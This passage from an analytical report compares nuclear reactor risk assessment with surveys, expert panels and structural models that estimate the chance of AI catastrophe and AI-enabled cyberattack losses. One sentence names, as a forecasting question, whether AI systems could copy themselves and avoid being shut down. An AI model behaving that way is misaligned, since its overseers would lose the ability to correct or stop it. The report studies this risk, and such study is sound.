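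The comparison is slightly unfair to the *Reactor Safety Study*, because severe core damage is a broader category than a core melt. This matters less than it seemed in 1982, since inspectors later found that about half of the core at Three Mile Island had melted. The accident could also have been bad luck. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had then accumulated was about 2%. But even without Three Mile Island, which accounts for about half of the precursor estimate, the near misses would put the frequency tens of times above the study's figure.

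The precursor estimate was very uncertain. William Cottrell, who directed the centre where Minarick and Kukielka worked, wrote in the preface that it could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by one or two orders of magnitude. If it was a hundred times too high, the correct figure would be close to the study's. He also asked whether anyone in early 1979 could have said if an accident like Three Mile Island was due every 4 years or every 100. The trees were mostly generic, and the analysts used engineering judgment to estimate how likely operators were to repair a failed system in time. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues examined the work in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983), but they wrote for Science Applications, the company that employed Minarick and Kukielka.

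The NRC sent a summary to the boards deciding on reactor licences. In it, Purple (1982, *Board Notification*) wrote that the estimate was much higher than those in past studies and was not an NRC position, and that changes the agency had required since the accidents should remove about 85% of the risk. Even with that reduction, the frequency would be about 5 to 14 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s. The next report in the series, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and found a lower average frequency, though the analysts could not show that every decrease behind it was statistically significant.

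Precursors are probably the best check available on the middle of an event tree, because they are far more common than accidents and can expose a sequence that modellers missed. But analysts still have to calculate the final step to core damage, using the same kind of tree and sometimes the same kind of judgment as in a PRA. Boring, Gertman and colleagues (2005), in *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events*, recommend that precursor analysts who lack data on a failure rate ask at least two experts, and preferably three.

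### Counting the accidents

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Everyone counts Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 as core-damage accidents, but the frequency depends on which other accidents are included and whether one counts accidents or damaged reactors.

| What to count | Number | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
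| The three accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors damaged in them (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus five partial melts at early reactors | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |

The five partial melts were at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland, Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia, and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France. Most involved only a few fuel elements, in types of reactor that are now rare or no longer used. People who want a figure for modern plants leave them out, and often leave out Chernobyl too, because its design was unstable at low power and had no full containment building. A single tsunami disabled the three Fukushima reactors, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often accidents start, but they do count as three damaged cores when estimating how many to expect.

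Each of these exclusions is reasonable, but together they can make the record meaningless, because engineers learn from every accident and can always explain afterwards why it will not recur. A fair count would use exclusion rules chosen before anyone looked at the accidents, and would leave out the excluded reactors' safe years as well as their accidents.

If every past reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the top of the range that Siu and colleagues give for American plants, the expected number of accidents so far would be two, and the probability of three or more about 32%. At 1 in 50,000, the expected number would be 0.4, and the probability of three or more below 1%. The worldwide accident record is therefore consistent with the highest PRA results but hard to reconcile with the lower ones, at least as averages over all past reactors.

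The worldwide accident record does not refute the models' estimates for today's American plants, which differ in design from many of the world's reactors and have changed a great deal since 1979. Those plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without core damage. This suggests that the frequency of core damage is probably below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year, but the record is too short to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

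Fukushima also exposed a gap in the plant's risk assessments that better data on pumps would not have filled. These did not cover flooding from outside, so they omitted the sequence of events that led to the accident. Seawater disabled the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once, which a fault tree could have represented as a common cause of failure.

### Whether the method itself is valid

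Critics from safety research have asked whether any industry has enough evidence to support quantitative risk analysis. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) found too little to show that the method is generally fit for its purpose. Defenders usually blame failures on poor analyses, not on the method. Rae and his colleagues replied that this helps only if reviewers can reliably tell a poor analysis from a good one, and they listed known flaws to make that easier. *Validity and Validation of Safety-Related Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviewed the literature and found that researchers had paid only moderate attention to validation and did not agree on what it should mean.

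Many nuclear engineers defend PRA on other grounds, as a way to find weak points. The NRC's 1994 review of its own uses of PRA identified the structure PRA brings to a safety issue as a particular strength, and listed uses such as deciding where to send inspectors. This defense has good support. The *Reactor Safety Study* had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors when most regulation concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. The better pump seals planned for Zion were worth fitting whether or not the estimated core damage frequency was exact.

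The defence has two limits. A model can rank only the routes it contains, so omitting tsunamis at Fukushima made the ranking wrong as well as the total. Regulators also use the absolute numbers. For example, Boring and colleagues tell precursor analysts to skip expert elicitation if a problem changes the core damage frequency by only about one in a million, which assumes that the model can measure a change that small.

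Operating records can support estimates of a pump's failure rate or the frequency of power losses to well within a factor of 10, and precursors can test parts of some accident sequences. Neither can confirm a very small total core damage frequency. To show with 95% confidence that this frequency is below one in a million per reactor-year, the industry would need three million reactor-years without a core damage accident, which would take today's fleet of about 420 reactors roughly 7,000 years. The plants would change many times over that period, so the early years would no longer be evidence about the later ones.

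## Surveys and panels that ask directly for the probability of AI catastrophe

Most of the numbers in the public debate about AI catastrophe are direct estimates of its overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict events, collects such estimates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions roughly once a month. In 2025 the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

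In the ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying within that period. Today that would be over 800 million people. The table gives the experts' median answers. The conditional medians come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) and the unconditional medians from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

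| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of people, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

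### Whether the answers fit together

If an expert's answers are consistent, the unconditional probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each scenario is, as in the rule in the first section. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, but with only the slow and rapid ones, the medians for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, those for 2050 25%, and those for 2100 38%. Both scenarios describe AI in 2030, so this chance should be the same whichever year the forecast is for, and the experts seem to contradict themselves.

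They may not have, because medians can break this rule even when every expert's answers follow it. Both invented panels in the next table have LEAP's medians for 2050.

| Expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.5% | 2% |
| B | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Median of A, B and C | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| D | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| E | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
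| F | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Median of D, E and F | 1% | 5% | 2% |

A, B and C each give consistent answers and think rapid progress has a 40% chance, although the medians of their answers imply 25%. D, E and F contradict themselves, because each gives an unconditional answer that lies outside the range of their two conditional answers.

Medians allow one weak test. If every expert is consistent and thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the unconditional median must lie between the medians for slow and rapid progress. LEAP's medians pass this test at all three dates. A failure would have shown that at least one expert didn't meet those conditions, but D, E and F also pass.

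A proper check would need each expert's own answers, including a probability for each scenario. LEAP's earlier question about the scenarios instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, but corrected its wording after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique posted on an internet forum, pointed out that they were predicted vote shares. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of it.

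The institute did make one comparison person by person, dividing each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Even perfect consistency would not make the answers accurate, because an expert who divided every answer by a thousand would be just as consistent.

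### Language models, and a looser definition

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI systems as well. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) puts a similar question to four leading language models and takes the median. The first results were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The probability for 2030 was 1.42 times as high under the assumption that AI capabilities would be near the high end of each model's own six-month forecast.

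In July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark. That is a reason to take these numbers seriously, but a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are known, and ordinary scoring rules barely penalise errors about rare events. A common rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an event's true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1% loses only about 0.0001 per question on average. One who says 60% when the true probability is 50% loses 0.01, a hundred times as much. A human or machine forecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still overestimate rare events a hundredfold.

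*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert considered only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, and spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

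If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest means were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

The highest of these is about seventy times LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, but "catastrophe" meant something different. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. LEAP also asked about a smaller event, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying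 the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figures. (This is only a rough guide, since both numbers are medians.)

Other features of the study probably raised its numbers too. A few high answers pull up a mean more than a median, and experts judged their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% took part, and worried people may have been more likely to accept.

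Saeri and colleagues also warn against reading the 18 figures as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance would equal the largest of the 18 figures, 21.5%. They do overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. Separate estimates for many risks can't be combined into an overall probability without a model of how the risks are related.

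### The same question in another format

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others. The table compares their median answers about AI with the two sets from 2026. All four groups used the same threshold, the death of 10% of humanity within five years.

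| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave lower long-range estimates than the 2022 experts, but the two groups were different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The language models' estimates were closest to those of the 2022 experts. Their training data may have included the tournament's results, in which case the agreement is not independent confirmation.

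Only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022, and they were an unusual group. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high answers about AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that general pessimism or optimism accounts for part of each number. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

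The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

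The experiment shows that members of the public had no stable number in mind, so neither set of answers is worth much. Asking for percentages may have inflated the first set, since people mostly meet percentages between 1 and 99. But the follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, and most of its examples may have been so improbable that they pulled the answers down. The lower figure is also hard to believe. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is less than one in a billion per year, while mammal species typically last something like a million years, which implies a yearly extinction risk of roughly one in a million.

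An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a critic answered that the effect was nearly six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller effect on experts could be large. If the format moved experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 1 in 33,000.

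No published experiment seems to have put both formats to experts, so the evidence is indirect. In the reply's favour, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they didn't avoid tiny percentages. Against it, *A major flaw* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". The questions differ slightly, but most people would expect similar answers, and these respondents were experts. In 2025 a member of the LEAP team said that the panel would test framing and that results would follow.

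### What opponents still disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute made a more intensive attempt to find out why people disagree about the risk from AI. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A takeover by AI that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

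According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would become more worried, and if not, the concerned group would become less worried. Averaged over both possible results, the answer should close about 1.2 percentage points, or 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, and most of the disagreement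 was about things that nobody will observe by 2030.

The institute found that the groups disagreed mainly about when AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These four questions are close to component parameters, so the participants had begun to split the problem as a modeller would, but they had no records or experiments to settle any of the parts.

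Differences over timing explained much of the gap. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Someone who saw only the estimates of 20% and 0.12% would think the groups disagreed much more about whether AI is dangerous at all.

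The two sides also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. An expert who states a probability directly has already chosen between these starting points, but readers can't tell from the number which one.

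### A forecast with one measurable part

In its 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics, the institute combined the two ways of asking. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%. The specialists then estimated the same probability assuming that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and the median rose to 1.5%. They still estimated the probability of the whole epidemic directly, but others could measure whether a model met the condition.

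Most of the specialists expected language models to reach this level only after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that a model OpenAI released in April 2025 had already reached that level before the institute published the forecasts.

That result is evidence against the experts' sense of timing, but it also shows the advantage of asking conditionally. A reader who had only the 0.3% estimate would have no principled way to revise it. With the conditional answer, the reader can use the same panel's estimate for a world with such models, 1.5%, without questioning the experts again. This assumes that their surprise about the test would not have changed their view of what it measures. An expert might reasonably decide that if a model could pass so soon, passing must be less dangerous than it had seemed. The outcome also doesn't show whether either estimate was right.

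LEAP has made a similar mistake about the pace of AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. If the panel generally underestimates progress, its unconditional answers about catastrophe give too little weight to the rapid scenario. Correcting this would raise the 2% for 2050, but to no more than about 5% unless the experts also changed their conditional answers.

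The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a more general version of the method, in which experts link many such questions in simplified Bayesian networks. The aim is to find the most informative questions, which is useful even if nobody trusts the final probability.

### The dispute over "p(doom)"

People who work on AI often call their personal probability of disaster their "p(doom)". The term reached a wider public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected other estimates. The highest was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel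 Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10 to 20% but called all such numbers wild guesses.

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and the meaning may change when one person repeats another's estimate. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The institute's article on AIRO gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction.

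Better definitions would solve that problem, but some critics object to the numbers themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on them. A probability can be well founded if it is calculated from many similar past cases, as in insurance, or from a well-tested theory. They found neither for extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal opinion expressed as a number. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan is one of LEAP's co-authors. Their objection also applies to structural models whose only inputs are experts' opinions.

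Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, makes that point more harshly, saying that computer models give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares them with the simulations of the 1970s that warned of overpopulation and environmental collapse. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether the numbers are useful. Forecasters usually learn by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens, which doesn't work for human extinction. Even an accurate number may not help with a decision. His example is a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might want it in laptops and game consoles.

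Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, would keep asking for probabilities but thinks a single number leaves out too much. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't have one, so the share that the evidence hasn't ruled out, which he calls Plausibility, is 4/6.

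Applied to AI, this means that an expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. The probability is then

p = C / (C + N)

An expert who assigns C = 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and N = 0.75 to the evidence against it has a probability of 25% and no ignorance. Another with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also has a probability of 25%, but is ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have agreed on the evidence for catastrophe, with C = 0.0005 for both, and disagreed only about the evidence against it, with N = 0.4995 for the sceptics and N = 0.0015 for the concerned group. From the arguments the groups gave, he thinks they probably disagreed about both.

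Lohn advises also asking experts how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. This takes little effort and would make their answers easier to interpret. Using the results in calculations is more doubtful. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and their combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% and on the rule used to combine the answers. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and says that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability.

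One argument for asking anyway is that people have to make decisions about AI, and any decision about how much to spend on safety implies some view of the risk. If they state that view as a number, others can at least criticise it. Murphy and colleagues complain that people debating AI in public rarely make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. LEAP's questions have definitions and dates, and many of them, such as those about cybercrime losses or the length of software tasks, will have answers within a few years. Those answers may show whose judgment is better.

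Even the low estimates are high enough to matter for some decisions. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 works out to about 1 in 64,000 per year, which is within the range of recent estimates for core damage at a single American reactor. Regulators take that risk very seriously, although far fewer lives are at stake. Many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

But this argument works only if the numbers are roughly right, so the format test matters most here. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That calculation is sensible if the probability is 2%, the public's first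 answer for AI in the format test. If it is 1 in 30 million, the public's second answer, removing the risk completely would save only about 270 lives in expectation.

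## Models of AI misuse filled with expert estimates

The closest AI counterpart to a reactor PRA is a method from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Experts estimate component parameters, such as how likely a criminal gang is to complete one step of an attack, but never state the probability of a catastrophe. A structural model turns their estimates into an expected loss in dollars per year. Most of the nine scenarios are crimes that already happen, so some records exist.

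### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Modellers can't cover every possible attack, so they start by choosing scenarios. A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method, and the categories for each allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues narrowed these down by asking which have been common, which are realistic and where AI is likely to help. They chose nine scenarios for the cyber models, with advice from four cybersecurity experts. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals aircraft designs.

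Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × loss per success

Counting attackers and attempts separately distinguishes two effects AI may have, drawing in new criminals and letting existing ones work faster. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. The model includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack, and experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded. If they can really imagine that earlier success, this avoids the mistake Yudkowsky complained of, multiplying probabilities that ignore the earlier stages.

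An attacker may have several ways to complete a step, so the models have AND and OR gates, as fault trees do. Murray and colleagues add a "choice" gate for attackers who have to commit to one method and can't try the other.

The modellers then estimate a baseline, the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI. They take it mainly from police reports, security companies and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. They often have to add many assumptions to these records. One scenario involves gangs that lock a medium-sized company's files and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of such gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 partners of the large ransomware operations, a figure that was partly assumed. They multiplied it by the estimated shares that are the right size, attack such companies, use the same kind of extortion and break in the same way. This gave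 about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

In an invented example, a gang can try two ways into a company's network, which work with probability 0.4 and 0.2. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. If the gang needed both, the AND gate would give 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Once inside, the gang must take control of the network and then persuade the victim to pay. With AI, the two ways in work with probability 0.5 and 0.3, and the table shows how the other numbers change.

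| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| P(gets in) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| P(takes control, once in) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| P(victim pays, once in control) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| P(attempt succeeds) | 0.078 | 0.117 | 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected loss per year | $15.6 million | $46.3 million | 3.0 |

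The expected loss triples, although none of the four quantities rises by more than half. This increase due to AI is called uplift. Because the quantities are multiplied together, Murray and colleagues divide the uplift among them by comparing logarithms. In the example, the number of gangs and the chance of success each account for 37% of the uplift, attempts for 17%, and the loss per success for 9%.

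### Asking about AI of a given ability

No records exist of how much a more capable AI system would help a gang, so the experts estimate this from test results. The modellers chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark for the human panel. For each task, the expert estimates the parameter's value, assuming that this is the hardest task an AI system can solve. This means that the system solves it at least nine times in ten, solves all the easier ones and usually fails at anything harder.

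For each question, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons in an online meeting where superforecasters question them. Afterwards they answer alone again and don't have to agree.

Asking this way is useful because the answers cover AI systems that don't exist yet. When a new system comes out, an analyst can get the risk from its test results without convening another panel, much as readers could update the epidemic forecasts once a model had passed the virology test.

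But real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent with published BountyBench results had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To place it on the scale, Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The benchmarks also test few of the skills that matter in some steps. Many of the experts found it hard to say what a puzzle about code implied for negotiating a ransom.

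Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers by repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run draws a value for every parameter from a single expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. An expert who expects AI to help criminals a great deal will probably give high answers throughout, so mixing several experts' answers in one run would make the total look more certain than it is.

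The procedure takes a lot of time and money. The ransomware model has ten parameters that depend on AI, with five tasks for each, so every expert gives 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed. The work can take each of them up to a month part-time, and SaferAI estimates that one scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000. To save effort, the modellers don't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This leaves out four steps in the ransomware model, and even if AI made all four certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would be only 1.7 times as high.

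### When to stop splitting

Murray and colleagues describe the trade-offs in dividing a question into narrower ones. Narrow questions are easier to judge because the expert doesn't have to weigh several factors at once. They also match the skills that benchmarks test and show which step matters most. But an expert asked a broad question, such as whether state hackers could get into a network, can draw on knowledge of how often they do, without listing the methods. A model that lists the methods will miss some. Experts may also picture a different mechanism for each narrow question, so the product of their answers may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

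They keep splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model separates the different ways AI could help. They stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would add more error than letting the expert consider every route at once. This usually happens when records show how often a step succeeds but not how attackers managed it. They also leave out steps that can fail only for a reason the model has already counted.

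For the same reason, they decided against a detailed tree of one typical company network. Data on particular networks are scarce, and the experts would have had to make far too many estimates. As a result, the experts still have to combine some probabilities mentally, which is hard. For example, a gang may need to move from one computer to another many times, but the model has only one probability for all these moves together.

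A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work on an internet forum, thought cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the AI system to them and asked for the yearly damage, without splitting the question into parts. Attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, and companies might spend more on defence as their losses grew. An expert can allow for both in a single estimate, unlike a model with fixed, independent parameters. The commenter also doubted the comparison with nuclear power, where the result depends much more on the structure of the model.

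SaferAI replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier and had agreed on them more readily, and that only a model shows where the risk comes from. The last reason is the strongest. In laboratory experiments, easier questions did not reliably produce better answers. On agreement, the commenter argued persuasively that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about the model's structure, which the organisers chose, and the model then hides their disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different scenarios. It also cited experiments in favour of splitting questions into parts, including those of Kleinmuntz and colleagues, but these used quiz questions and averaged the parts, so they provide little evidence about a product of ten uncertain numbers.

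Nobody has compared the two methods on these scenarios. SaferAI would like to do so and use the direct estimates to correct the model, but has lacked the time and money. Asking the panel a single direct question before the other 50 would add little to the cost and would show how far apart the two answers are.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which is probably closer to the systems of late 2026. Murray and colleagues found the largest uplift from the 2025 systems in the simplest scenario, fraud by an amateur using deceptive emails. Otherwise, AI did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers. No single one of the four quantities explained most of the uplift across the scenarios,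 and attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In the ransomware scenario, the only one the human panel estimated, the ranking of the steps may be more useful than the total. Without AI, gangs failed more often at gaining administrator privileges than at spreading through the network, while with the AI of 2025 they failed more often at spreading. A company could use this to decide where to strengthen its defences. The total is less reliable. The average uplift was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a few very high results account for much of it, as one expert's opinion did in some of the earthquake studies.

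For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They assigned it five professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and intelligence analyst, and asked for estimates from each. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the uplift in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

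The comparison shows that most of the nine results would probably have been quite different if people had supplied the estimates, but not which group was right. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one language model played all five. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions implied that it could solve the easier ones too.

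The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, illustrate another problem. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But part of the reduction came from the way the model handles ranges. For quantities without a natural upper limit, it uses a curve whose mean is

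(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

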